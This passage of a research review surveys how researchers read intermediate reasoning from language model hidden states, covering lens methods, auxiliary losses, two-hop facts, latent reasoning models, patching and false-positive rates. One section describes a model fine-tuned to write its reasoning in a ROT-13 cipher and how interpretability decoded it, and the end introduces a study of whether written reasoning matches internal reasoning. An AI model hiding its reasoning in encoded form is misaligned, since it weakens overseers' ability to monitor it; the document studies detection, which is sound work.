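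The model had learned the held-out facts and would answer "Hay" when asked who Russ was married to. But unlike a partial computation in the random-table experiments, the single-fact question is not the beginning of the two-hop question, and the model produces "Hay" in its reply, several tokens after the question. So learning the fact does not require any state at "Russ's spouse" to read as "Hay". The auxiliary loss did require this for the 450 training chains, but the model apparently memorised which token to produce for each chain.

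The held-out states never became readable, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if they did. This loss did not teach the model to carry out the first lookup at the chosen position. Another obstacle, Balesni and colleagues suggest, is that a representation trained to produce b as an output may not work as the input to a second lookup. The embed-lens loss seems to address this, but it also failed to generalise, so its results cannot confirm or refute the explanation.

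They acknowledge that both losses train the model to perform the first lookup but not to use its result. A loss that rewarded the state's influence on the final answer would need second-order gradients, which are hard to compute for a large model. They also kept the mixture of facts fixed, with two single facts and one two-hop fact for each b, which may not push the model enough to learn a general method. Finally, facts learned in fine-tuning may differ from those learned in pretraining.

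### Losses on running sums and on every layer

An auxiliary loss can work very well if the intermediate result follows a rule. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, writing the digits of the product from right to left. Each output digit depends on a running sum

ĉ_k = (sum of all products a_i·b_j with i + j = k) + carry

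where a_i and b_j are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right. The output digit is the last digit of ĉ_k, and the rest is carried. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 8, then 6 + 4 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408.

With ordinary training, a 2-layer model got fewer than 1% of products completely right, and so did a 12-layer model. Bai and colleagues then attached a linear regression head w_h to each of two attention heads in the second layer and penalised its error:

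L_aux = average of (w_h · ATT_h − ĉ_k)²

ATT_h is the output of attention head h, and the average covers both heads and all eight output digits. The 2-layer model then reached 99% accuracy.

Much of the difference from the two-hop experiment comes from the task. Every running sum follows the same rule, and the model had about 80,000 examples to learn it from. No rule determines an invented character's spouse, so the model must retrieve a separate fact for each character.

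This success did not involve vocabulary alignment. The running sum can exceed 300, while the token at that position is a single digit, and Bai and colleagues read the sum through trained weights outside the unembedding matrix. The jump in accuracy is strong evidence that the loss changed how the model computes its answer, but weaker evidence that the model reads the sum along w_h, because the loss may have helped mainly by making attention collect the right digits. One attention head did learn to attend to all the needed digits at once. Changing the hidden state only along w_h would show whether the next digit depends on that component.

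Early-exit training comes closer to vocabulary alignment. It prepares a model to stop at an intermediate layer by scoring the output prediction at several layers:

L = Σ_ℓ λ_ℓ · CE(y, W_U · Norm(h_ℓ))

Here y is the target token and λ_ℓ is the weight given to layer ℓ. On ordinary text, this loss would probably make intermediate results harder to read. For example, the target at "Imagine" is "is", so the loss would push every supervised layer to rank "is" above "John". With partial computations in an artificial task, the loss would require b to be readable at x₂ in every supervised layer, including the layer that supplies the second lookup. That lookup could still use an unreadable copy of b elsewhere in the same state.

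Some latent reasoning models apply a similar loss to written reasoning steps. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) applies this loss through the model's own output head or a separate decoder.

### Transformers built to be legible

In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) tried to make individual components readable from the start of training. The most obvious design tied each attention head's output to the token embeddings, so that anything the head wrote would decode to tokens. The output was readable, but the design failed. The heads learned to write the same thing in every context, because promoting common words was the easiest way to reduce the loss.

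The later designs constrain what a component detects and leave its output free. For a feed-forward layer with input x, Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, computes

A = σ(W_a x), B = σ(W_b x)

where the sigmoid function σ keeps every value between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit then computes either A·B, meaning "A and B", or A·(1 − B), meaning "A and not B". An extra penalty, the average of v(1 − v) over the values v of A and B, pushes them towards 0 or 1. If a value has mean μ, then

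average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

The penalty is zero both for a value that is always 0 and for a value that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, but only the second responds to the input. The penalty drove most values to constants, and only 2% of the values in the feed-forward layers remained useful detectors. Oskin fixed this by also penalizing values whose variance falls below 0.003, and let each unit learn how much to use the logical operation instead of a conventional activation function. In the best model, 78% of the feed-forward values were decisive and varied with the input.

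Performance fell only slightly in these tests. At 125 million parameters, with one training run per design, the models matched a conventional transformer on most measures of language quality. One attention design was worse at predicting the last word of a passage. Feed-forward layers became unstable late in training when more than about half of their units were fixed logical operators.

In Oskin's terms, a unit detects something if it responds decisively to particular inputs, and it has a name if its output decodes to a recognisable category of tokens. Although 78% of the feed-forward values passed the detection test, only 38.7% had a name under ordinary vocabulary projection, or 65.3% when a tuned lens was also allowed. The rest had no clear name under either method, even though Oskin had designed the model to be legible. Units that detect abstract patterns, such as the boundary between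 clauses, tended to be in this group.

Having a decodable output also did not make a unit easier to control. When Oskin edited units to promote a chosen token, the decodable ones tended to cause more unwanted changes elsewhere. How decisively a unit fired was a better predictor of a clean edit. Even a damaged model can have a high legibility score. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight conventional models that differed only in their random seeds, and three failed to reach normal quality. The weights of those three better predicted which inputs drive a unit, with scores of 41 to 49, compared with 34 to 38 for the five good models.

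Another of Oskin's editing experiments distinguishes outputting a word from processing it. He tried to make the model continue a text as if "France" had appeared in it. Adding the embedding of "France" late in the network made the model likely to output "France", but moved its predictions far from those it makes when the word is present, with a KL divergence of 13 to 30. Adding the average difference between middle-layer states with and without France in the context reduced the divergence from 0.77 to 0.45 and made "Paris" and "French" more likely. The edits differed in both layer and vector, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the vector.

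### Aligning a state with what the model reads

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) makes the better-controlled comparison, holding the layer and everything else constant. Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on new facts, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat the new fact but often failed when asked for the head of state of that person's country. They already knew who the country's head of state was, so the difficulty was connecting that to the new fact.

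Shi took the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. An auxiliary loss pulled this state h towards a target e at one layer (layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B):

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

For Shi's own method, e is the state that the original model has in that layer when it reads "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". A second term keeps the states for other people unchanged. Shi then replaced only the target and measured accuracy on 213 two-hop questions. These are the ranges over the three models:

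| Target for the state | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 0.30 |
| Output vector of the entity | 0.22–0.23 |
| Input vector of the entity | 0.25–0.27 |
| Original model's state after reading another entity | 0.15–0.23 |
| Original model's state after reading the right entity | 0.62–0.71 |
| Original model's state when about to repeat the entity's name | 0.49–0.67 |

Aligning the hidden state with the state that the model itself forms from the token's input vector by that layer helped. Aligning it with the input vector directly did not help, and aligning it with the output vector was worse than adding no target. Composition therefore does not need input alignment in the literal sense of a match with the embedding.

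The comparison is somewhat biased against the two token vectors, because a real hidden state at layer 24 contains much besides the entity's identity, and pulling the whole state towards one token's vector may remove components that later layers need. Balesni and colleagues' logit-lens loss avoids this problem because it constrains only the token scores, yet it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, with accuracies of 0.26 to 0.30. Shi also varied the weights of both their losses from 0.01 to 10 on a separate set of questions and found no setting that helped. On Balesni and colleagues' own questions that combine an invented fact with a real one, the logit-lens loss raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 0.17 to 0.22, while Shi's method reached 0.49.

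The last row of the table shows that a hidden state can both lead the model to say the name and be usable by the model. The target in that row comes from a prompt in which the model is about to repeat the name, and the model repeats it at least 99% of the time. Shi attributes this compatibility to the state also carrying the model's own representation of the entity, which the bare output vector lacks.

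Patching confirms that the models use the state Shi aligned. When Shi put the original entity's state back into models trained with the new method, two-hop accuracy fell from 0.51–0.53 to 0.12–0.31. Patching the right state into a conventionally fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B at the same position raised its accuracy from 0.21–0.28 to about 0.55 without further training. With an unrelated entity's state, accuracy was at most 0.20.

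Training a hidden state to align with a target can therefore make the model use that state, but the target that worked was the model's own representation of the entity. There is no comparable evidence for alignment with an output token. Balesni and colleagues' loss did not produce readable states on new questions, and Lin and colleagues' simplified model did not use the readable result to produce its answer.

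The successful target does not have to be readable as a token either. At the end of "This is about Japan", the model has to predict what follows "Japan", so there is little reason for its state there to rank "Japan" first. Shi also applied vocabulary projection to 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B knew from pretraining. Where the text stated the object of the fact, the object was among the ten highest-ranked tokens for 78% of the facts. At the end of a phrase that only described the object, it was among the top ten for at most 0.1% of the facts in any layer from 8 to 26. The model can still answer about half of the two-hop questions that depend on such phrases.

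## What token readouts find in large language models

In the experiments on small transformers, the researchers chose which single facts the model would see. They cannot do this for a pretrained language model, whose training text is fixed and often secret, so they can only apply vocabulary projection to the finished model and check whether intermediate results appear. The results often do appear, but the rate depends heavily on the token position, the type of intermediate result and the rules for counting a success.

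### Two-hop questions in pretrained models

Li and colleagues looked for b at the last token of two-hop questions. In LLaMA-2-7B, b's average probability peaked in the middle layers and the answer's probability peaked later. They rescaled both curves to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show the order of the peaks but not how probable b became or how often it ranked first.

The same pattern appeared when the question named b outright, as in "the home country of association football". So a readable b at the last token does not prove that the model inferred b, since the model also moves b there when the question states it. The similarity does fit Biran and colleagues' hypothesis that a two-hop question triggers the same process as a question that names the entity.

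Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses b by editing the state at the last token. They tried to give b's tokens the lowest score in the vocabulary while changing all other scores as little as possible. In both LLaMA-2-7B and the smaller OpenAlpaca-3B, edits in layers 15 to 20 lowered the probability of the final answer. Applying the same edit to the scores of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect. Ordinary patching replaces the whole state, but this edit targets the component that vocabulary projection reads. The result is therefore evidence that later layers use that component.

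The edit was weaker than this description suggests. LLaMA-2-7B has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 coordinates in each hidden state, so in general no state can give b the lowest score and leave every other score unchanged. Li and colleagues used the least-squares approximation. An edit of this kind to a single token moves that token's score on average by only 4,096/32,000, or about 13%, of the intended amount. The random tokens are also an imperfect control. If b already scores highly, giving it the lowest score takes a larger change than doing the same to a typical token, so part of the difference could come from the size of the edit.

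When the model had learned both facts but still failed, it often answered with b, which was the most common error (36%) in a sample of 200 examples. For example, LLaMA-2-7B answered "France" when asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship. The last token is therefore a good place to look for b, because b is a serious candidate for the output there.

A model can answer a question correctly without computing an intermediate result. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset allowed shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that often appears with the subject in text. They built a dataset of 7,232 questions whose subject and answer never appear together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents, and tested 41 models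 on it. A typical question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born.

Among questions for which they knew both facts, the best models correctly answered about 80% when the intermediate result was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. Yang and colleagues also found that models represented the intermediate result more often in the kinds of question they answered well. An average over the whole dataset would hide this difference, because the intermediate result is a year in 6,975 of the questions and a country in only 166.

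### Single facts in ordinary text

Ordinary text contains many statements such as "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon". They resemble the partial computations that made b readable in the random-table experiments, and a large model is trained on far more of them, in far more forms. It also has to output "John" after many other descriptions, such as "the husband of Yoko Ono was". A shared format close to the vocabulary would be useful under these conditions, so ordinary pretraining may make alignment common even if no one aims for it.

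In the random-table task, a partial computation makes b the target at x₂ itself, but English usually puts the name at least one token after the description, as in "the performer of Imagine, John Lennon". Ordinary text therefore trains the last hidden state at the comma to read as "John", but not the one at "Imagine".

We should therefore expect b to be readable more often at the end of an unfinished sentence than at the end of a description inside that sentence. The observations fit this. Li and colleagues found b at the last token of the question, while Shi almost never found it near the top of the ranking at the end of a description.

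However, how often text states individual facts cannot fully explain these results. Text states people's birth years very often, and Yang and colleagues counted only questions for which the model could correctly state both facts. Yet the models rarely succeeded when the intermediate result was a year. Perhaps text rarely uses a birth year to look up a second fact, as it often does with a country.

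The explanation would be hard to test by removing data. If the training text never required the model to output "John Lennon" after a mention of the song, the model might not learn the fact in that direction, and there would be no intermediate result to read.

### Reasoning in a cipher and in other languages

Fine-tuning can change what a model writes without removing its existing alignment. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They trained it to write that reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The final answers stayed in English. Training used about 85,500 examples and left the embedding and unembedding matrices unchanged.

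Fang and Marks then asked the model 50 questions that each required it to identify a person and a state. One asked for the capital of the birth state of the first American woman in space. In its encoded reasoning, the model named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time. While the model was spelling out an encoded word, vocabulary projection often gave the English word, most reliably around layer 58 of 80.

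They also reconstructed whole passages of reasoning without using the cipher. They took the top token at each position, removed repetitions and had a small language model turn the result into fluent English. A larger model then compared this text with the true reasoning and scored transcripts from layer 58 much higher than those from layer 40. Keeping only high-scoring tokens improved the transcripts further.

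The readable word here is one that the model is already writing in encoded form, so the experiment is weak evidence about intermediate results that the model never writes. But it shows that states can remain aligned with English tokens while the model is trained to write only encoded ones. The alignment probably dates from pretraining. Fang and Marks used low-rank weight updates, which act in only a few directions, and acknowledge that this may have preserved the original representations. A code that developed during reinforcement learning might be further from English.

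They compare their result with earlier work on multilingual models by Wendler and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, both from 2024. In those models, the middle layers represent text from different languages in a form anchored to one dominant language. The next-token loss on French text can hardly be the direct cause of English-like states, because the right next token is rarely an English word. More likely, the middle layers reuse a format learned mainly from the language with the most training text. If so, the mix of languages in the data helps determine which tokens a state resembles.

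The best test would be to train the same architecture on different proportions of two languages and see whether the readout favors whichever language is more common in the training data. Existing models are harder to compare because they also differ in their vocabularies. A vocabulary built mostly from English text gives many English words a single token and splits more words in other languages into several, which makes English easier to read out regardless of what the hidden states contain.

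A readout can also appear to fail because of which token the researcher scores. If they score only the French word for b, they may record a low rank even when the English word has the highest score.

### How latent reasoning models use hidden states

A latent reasoning model carries out its steps in hidden vectors instead of written text. Most of the evidence on reading these steps comes from two designs, Coconut and CODI. An ordinary model chooses a token at each position and receives that token's embedding as its next input. Coconut instead feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input. CODI does the same, but passes the state through a small network first. After a fixed number of these latent steps, usually six, the model goes back to writing text.

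Unlike in an ordinary transformer, the last hidden state at one position therefore affects later positions. If that state reads as "30", the next step receives the same vector that produced this readout. With tied embeddings, this vector may resemble the input embedding of "30".

Coconut and CODI apply no token loss at the latent steps, so training does not directly require those steps to be readable as tokens. But both models learn from written reasoning. Coconut starts as a model that writes out every step, and training replaces the written steps with latent ones until all are latent. CODI trains one network to solve problems both with written steps and with latent steps. It also trains the hidden state just before the latent version's answer to be close to the corresponding state in the written version.

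### Decoding arithmetic steps

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained both designs from GPT-2 Small and from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used GSM8k-Aug, a set of arithmetic word problems with up to eight steps, and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. In the puzzles, the model must use a list of "is a" statements to decide whether something belongs to a category.

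Dilgren and Wiegreffe first ended the latent reasoning early to see whether the answers changed. On the puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps at all. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their written tokens before their answers settled. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained individual models to answer both with and without latent steps. On the puzzles, the two modes differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Latent reasoning's good results on the puzzles apparently come from its training, so only the arithmetic problems could show how the models use latent steps.

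In one arithmetic problem, the task is to find the total time Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In a Coconut model based on GPT-2, the tokens 30, 40 and 70 ranked first at three different latent positions, in that order.

To check this at scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used plain vocabulary projection to take the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent position. They then searched backwards from the answer and counted a solution as found if the numbers needed for each step appeared before that step's result. They found at least one expected solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered ones.

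These rates count numbers in the question as available to any step. Coconut based on GPT-2 reached 93% under this rule and 65% when every number had to appear in the latent steps. For the other three models, the rate fell from 65–71% to 8–17%. Those models mostly hold intermediate results in readable form and presumably get the other numbers from the question through attention. The higher figures are therefore the relevant ones for reading b, but they include correctly answered one-step problems, where the search always succeeds because the answer is present by definition and the question supplies the other numbers.

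As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the top ten tokens do not contain enough numbers to match arbitrary solutions. But the real solution has an advantage in this comparison, because a solution from another problem usually has a different answer and uses numbers that are not in the question. A fairer control would keep the question's numbers and the right answer, and change only the intermediate results.

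A second method did not require the solution in advance. It took the highest-ranked whole number at each latent step and proposed a calculation that could have produced it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then changed one number in the question and checked whether the readout changed as the calculation predicted. For 93% of the correct answers from Coconut based on GPT-2, they found a full solution in which every step passed at least one of three such tests. For 67%, they found one in which every step passed all three. This is better evidence than a single match, because a number that appears by coincidence would rarely change in the right way, but it doesn't show that later steps use the number.

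Written reasoning in training offers a simple explanation for these findings. Before Coconut's first step becomes latent, the model has to write "30" in that step, so its states already lead to this token. Replacing the written step then puts little pressure on the model to represent the result differently. CODI continues to write the steps in its other mode, with the same weights. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore warn that vocabulary projection may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, without written solutions to imitate.

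### The same readouts without latent feedback

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) asked whether readable steps depend on feeding hidden states back into the model. Their most important control was a pause-token model, which goes through Coconut's training stages but receives the same learned vectors at the latent positions for every problem. They also tested a version of Coconut that mixed up the training stages, a model trained to write its reasoning, and the original pretrained model with latent positions forced on it.

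They applied plain vocabulary projection to the last hidden state at each latent position and counted a hit if the decoded tokens included any intermediate result from the written solution. They also measured accuracy with the latent positions present and with them removed. The results on arithmetic are in per cent:

| Model | GPT-2: hits | GPT-2: accuracy with / without latent positions | Llama: hits | Llama: accuracy with / without latent positions |
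|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.4 | 1.4 / – | 30.7 | 7.7 / – |
| Written reasoning | 28.2 | 41.9 / – | 27.4 | 53.3 / – |
| Pause tokens | 62.1 | 26.4 / 21.4 | 58.2 | 26.8 / 3.9 |
| Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 / 7.7 | 72.5 | 33.2 / 12.1 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 42.1 | 30.8 / 39.1 | 9.0 | 51.7 / 49.4 |
| CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 / 25.6 | 30.2 | 44.6 / 23.5 |

The first two GPT-2 rows come closest in this literature to a controlled change in a language model's training data. Both models start from the same pretrained weights, and neither learned to use latent positions. Training on written solutions raised the hit rate from 0.4% to 28.2%. The pause-token model, which also learned from written solutions, had the highest hit rate of all the GPT-2 models. Readable steps therefore don't require feeding hidden states back, and the results support the explanation that readability comes from training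 on written reasoning.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by contrast, had a hit rate of 30.7% before any training on this task, about the same as CODI's. Its pretraining or instruction tuning may have included enough worked arithmetic to make intermediate results readable. Some hits may also be coincidences, since a number copied from the question can equal an intermediate result. Searching for the intermediate results of unrelated problems, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did, would help estimate how many hits are coincidences.

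The hit rate was a poor predictor of how much a model's accuracy depended on its latent positions. The GPT-2 pause-token model had the most readable positions but lost only 5 percentage points of accuracy without them. Coconut with mixed stages became more accurate without its latent positions, even though patching showed that they strongly affected its output when present.

Averages over positions also hide a regular pattern in CODI based on GPT-2. Its hit rate was between 70% and 75% at the first, third, fifth and seventh positions, and at most 0.5% at the positions in between. Aswal and colleagues also tested whether each position held the result of the step with the same number. The match got much worse at later positions, and they interpret this as evidence against an ordered record of the steps. But a model that stores a result at every other position would fail this test even if it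 kept the results in order, and few problems have enough steps to fill the later positions.

Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in which a small change to the latent states most affects the loss, to find the parts of those states that matter. In CODI based on GPT-2, an average of 36 of the 768 directions accounted for 95% of this sensitivity on arithmetic. Removing them reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions did not. The next step would be to check whether the readable part of the state lies in these directions.

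Some researchers supervise the latent steps directly. Aswal and colleagues cite SIM-CoT, by Wei and colleagues, as evidence that this can make the steps interpretable. SIM-CoT also reports that implicit reasoning can become unstable when scaled up, with latent states becoming more alike and drifting away from the vocabulary. Aswal and colleagues caution that stronger supervision might make a model depend more on its latent steps without making them a faithful account of its reasoning.

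More elaborate readouts still need such tests. Aswal and colleagues mention a case in which the Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggested a strategy, but interventions on the same directions did not support it.

### Reconstructing steps with a learned map

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, used a learned decoder as well as plain projection. (They are a different team from the Chang and colleagues who trained transformers on random tables.) They studied versions of Coconut and CODI with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear map on 1,000 arithmetic problems to turn a step's latent vectors into the hidden state the model has after writing that step out.

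The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61. Plain vocabulary projection ranked the right token from the step first only 38% of the time. This difference could mean that the latent steps contain more than their token readouts show, but the two scores measure different things. Hidden states at the ends of written steps probably have a large component in common, so a map that always produced their average might get a high cosine similarity without recovering anything about the particular problem. Checking whether each mapped state is closest to the right problem's written step could rule this out.

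Ablations by Chang, Bai and colleagues give limited support to their description of the early latent vectors as "causal hubs". Removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of the answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Small edits designed to favour a particular answer changed 21.5% to 24.1%. The model can therefore respond to its latent vectors, but most of its answers do not require them.

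### A task with known intermediate states

In arithmetic word problems, a model can reach the answer by several routes. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, gave CODI a task with an exact sequence of states:

s₁ = x₁, and s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the states are 7, 22 and 39 (89 mod 50). The intermediate result is 22, and the answer is 39. The CODI model, a small transformer with three layers, learned to write out each state in one mode and to use six latent steps in the other.

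In problems with two calculations, like this example, the intermediate result was readable at all six latent steps. Plain projection gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and linear probes identified it almost perfectly. The readouts alone might suggest that all six latent steps contribute to the answer.

Liang and Pan then changed x₂, which changes the intermediate result, and patched in states from the original run. Patching the position just before the first latent step could restore the right answer every time. Patching the first latent step restored about 80% of the answers and the second about 70%, but patching any later one restored none. In another experiment, they let the answer position attend to only one of these positions at a time. Each of the first four latent steps alone recovered most of the accuracy.

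The third and fourth steps therefore hold copies the model can use, but correcting either copy is not enough while the earlier steps still hold the wrong value. The fifth and sixth steps failed both tests, although the intermediate result was readable there too.

With four or more calculations, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably decodable. The model had learned to write out every intermediate state, so training on written reasoning does not fully explain which results are decodable. Linear probes could not find the earlier results either, so a mismatch with the vocabulary is probably not the cause. Liang and Pan argue that the model can take shortcuts because some inputs erase information. With x_t = 10, for example, the states 7 and 12 both lead to 21, so the model no longer needs to distinguish them.

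If the modulus is prime, every nonzero input keeps different states distinct, so these shortcuts are unavailable. The readable steps then largely disappeared, but accuracy also fell, so the missing readouts may reflect a failure to do the calculation rather than a correct calculation in an unreadable code.

### Cases that readouts miss

All these studies find readable results more easily than unreadable ones. If "30" ranks first at the right step and changes correctly with the question, it is a good candidate for an intermediate result. If no expected number appears, the model may have used an unreadable code, computed the answer another way or relied on a shortcut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found no expected solution for 29% to 35% of the correct answers from three of their four models, but this doesn't show how many of those answers, if any, relied on unreadable steps.

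The problems chosen also favour readable results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method worked only with distinct numbers that are single tokens, which left 460 problems. Two-hop studies need questions with a known intermediate entity. A success rate on such problems may not apply to reasoning whose intermediate results have no short name.

To identify an unreadable result, a researcher needs separate evidence that the model uses it. Shi's patching experiments provided this evidence for entities that were almost never readable at the end of a description. Most of the studies of latent reasoning models tested causal effects for whole positions or averaged them over many problems, so they cannot show how many individual readout failures were unreadable results that the model used.

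## What a successful or failed readout allows a researcher to conclude

Vocabulary projection shows whether the token for an intermediate result b ranks near the top for one hidden state. It does not show whether later layers use that state, so a result may be readable or unreadable, and the state used or unused. All four combinations occur in real models, and each can lead researchers to a different mistake.

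| Hidden state | Mistaken conclusion | Evidence that identifies the case |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and used | The model uses this state in every task that involves b | Swapping only the component that reads as b changes the answer to match |
| Readable but unused | The model reached its answer through b | Patching the state changes nothing, and the model fails when this state is its only source of b |
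| Unreadable but used | The model skipped the first lookup | Patching the state produces the answer that the other run's b predicts |
| Unreadable and unused | The model never computed b | Patching the state changes nothing, and neither does patching the other places that could hold b |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example of a state that is both readable and used. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the Jacobian lens shows "spider" partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". The edit changed only the readable component, so later layers must use that component, which patching the whole state could not have shown.

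Even then, the result holds only for the task tested. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the same way. Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish, so it did not use the swapped component for that task.

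Researchers can easily mistake readable but unused states for reasoning steps. In a latent reasoning model trained on modular arithmetic, the intermediate result was readable at all six latent steps, but the last two steps had no detectable effect on the answer. The opposite mistake is likely with the small transformers trained only on complete two-hop examples. Their states did not read as b, so a researcher might conclude that the models took a shortcut, but patching showed that their answers depended on those states.

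When a state is neither readable nor used, the model may still have computed b at another position, so the absence of b from one state is weak evidence of a shortcut.

### An order for the tests

To find out whether a model uses b, a researcher should begin with the tests that assume the least about how the model represents it. Patching assumes nothing about the format, while vocabulary projection assumes a particular direction for every token.

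The first step is to locate the state by patching one layer and position at a time, rather than choosing the location from a readout. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the components where a behaviour is most visible are not necessarily those where intervention works best. In their case studies, the most effective interventions were outside the attention heads that earlier lens studies had examined.

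Patching can miss a state if the model keeps several copies of b, as the modular arithmetic model did, because changing one copy may have no effect while the others stay the same. Patching several positions together would reveal such copies. Patching can also wrongly suggest that a state holds b, because a state may affect the answer by carrying the song title, from which the model has yet to compute b.

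In Ye and colleagues' cross-query test, a state that represents John Lennon should make the model answer "Liverpool" when it is inserted into a question about another performer's birthplace. Anthropic ran a related test on four questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency. The same swap of "France" for "China" in each question changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. A single swap could not have changed all four answers if each question had relied on a separate representation of the country.

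A failure in this test is harder to interpret because the second lookup may not work yet (as in models that have only memorised their training data) or the state may mix b with another input. A success does not show that the first lookup is complete. If the state contains only "Imagine" and "performer", later layers could still compute John Lennon in the new query and then retrieve Liverpool.

Clustering a model's hidden states helps to determine whether it has identified a song's performer. If it has, states for different songs by John Lennon should be more similar to one another than to states for songs by other performers, and this similarity should appear at the layer where the first lookup finishes. The researcher can shuffle the performers' names among the songs many times to see how large a difference in similarity arises by chance. The questions also need to ask for different facts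 about each performer. If every question about Lennon asks for his spouse, states near the end of the network may cluster because they share the answer "Yoko Ono".

This test depends on grouping the states by the right variable. In the task where x₂ had a second route to the answer, a researcher who grouped the states by b alone instead of by b and x₂ together would have found almost no structure. Clustering can also miss b when it occupies a small part of a large vector.

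Projecting the state onto the vocabulary makes sense only after patching has identified the layer and position to use. The researcher should decide beforehand which tokens count as b and how high they must rank. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, projecting a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower puts "France" first and "Paris" third. Patching that state into a sentence about the Colosseum changes the completion from "Rome" to "Paris". A rule that accepted only the top token would have counted this state as a miss. If b ranks highly, swapping only that component of the state will show whether the model uses it.

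If b does not rank highly, a different decoder may still find it. The tuned lens is one option, but it can show the final answer instead of b. The Jacobian lens partly avoids this but can also miss results that a better version finds. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which sorts each layer's hidden states into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian matrix for each cluster. Learned weights then combine the matrices, mostly by discarding clusters that give poor readouts. In this preliminary work, the J++ lens recovered intermediate results more reliably than the original. The language model's states had not changed, so at least some of the original lens's failures came from the decoder.

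A probe can find codes that no token-based method would detect, but it may find information that the model never uses. Control tasks guard against memorisation, but not against a probe that computes b itself, as the probe that added two digits did. Therefore, after a probe succeeds, the researcher should change the state along the direction the probe found and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

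### False positives from searching many places

Suppose a task has 50 tokens and a researcher counts b as found if it is among the 10 highest-ranked. A random ranking would succeed with probability 10/50, or 0.2. If the researcher accepts a hit at any of 8 layers and the layers are independent, the probability of at least one false hit is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

With two token positions instead of one, the probability rises to 0.97. Even if only first place counts, the probability over 8 layers at one position is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 0.15.

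The residual connection carries most of each state into the next layer, so layers are not independent. The true probability for one position therefore probably lies between 0.2 and 0.83, but the calculation does not narrow the range further.

Chance hits can be common even with a large vocabulary. If later layers raise all 50 task tokens above the rest, as they seemed to in the random-table models, the probability that b lands in the top 10 by chance is again about 0.2.

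The remedy is to run the same search for a wrong intermediate result of the same kind, such as Bruce Springsteen in the question about "Imagine". If the search finds the right performer in 90% of questions and a wrong one in 83%, a hit multiplies the odds in favour of the right performer by only 0.90/0.83, or about 1.08. If a search of one layer chosen in advance found the right performer in 90% of questions and a wrong one in 20%, the factor would be 4.5.

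The risk of a false hit grows as better tools let researchers train more lenses. Pettyjohn and colleagues made training efficient enough to fit 482 lenses to LLaMA-3.3-70B. If each lens had an independent 1% chance of a false hit, the chance of at least one would be over 99%. Researchers can avoid much of this risk by choosing the location on one set of questions and measuring the hit rate on another.

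### A study that pools its detections

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (September 2026) shows how false hits and misses can both affect a conclusion. The study measures whether a model's written reasoning agrees with its internal reasoning. For a question such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", the researchers check whether the model names Justin Bieber in writing and whether a probe detects him in the model's hidden states.

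The main probe reads one layer per model, chosen on validation data, and counts a detection at the end of "Hailey Bieber" either in the question or in the first written step, just before the model writes "is Justin Bieber". A detection in the written step may only reflect the word the model is preparing to write.

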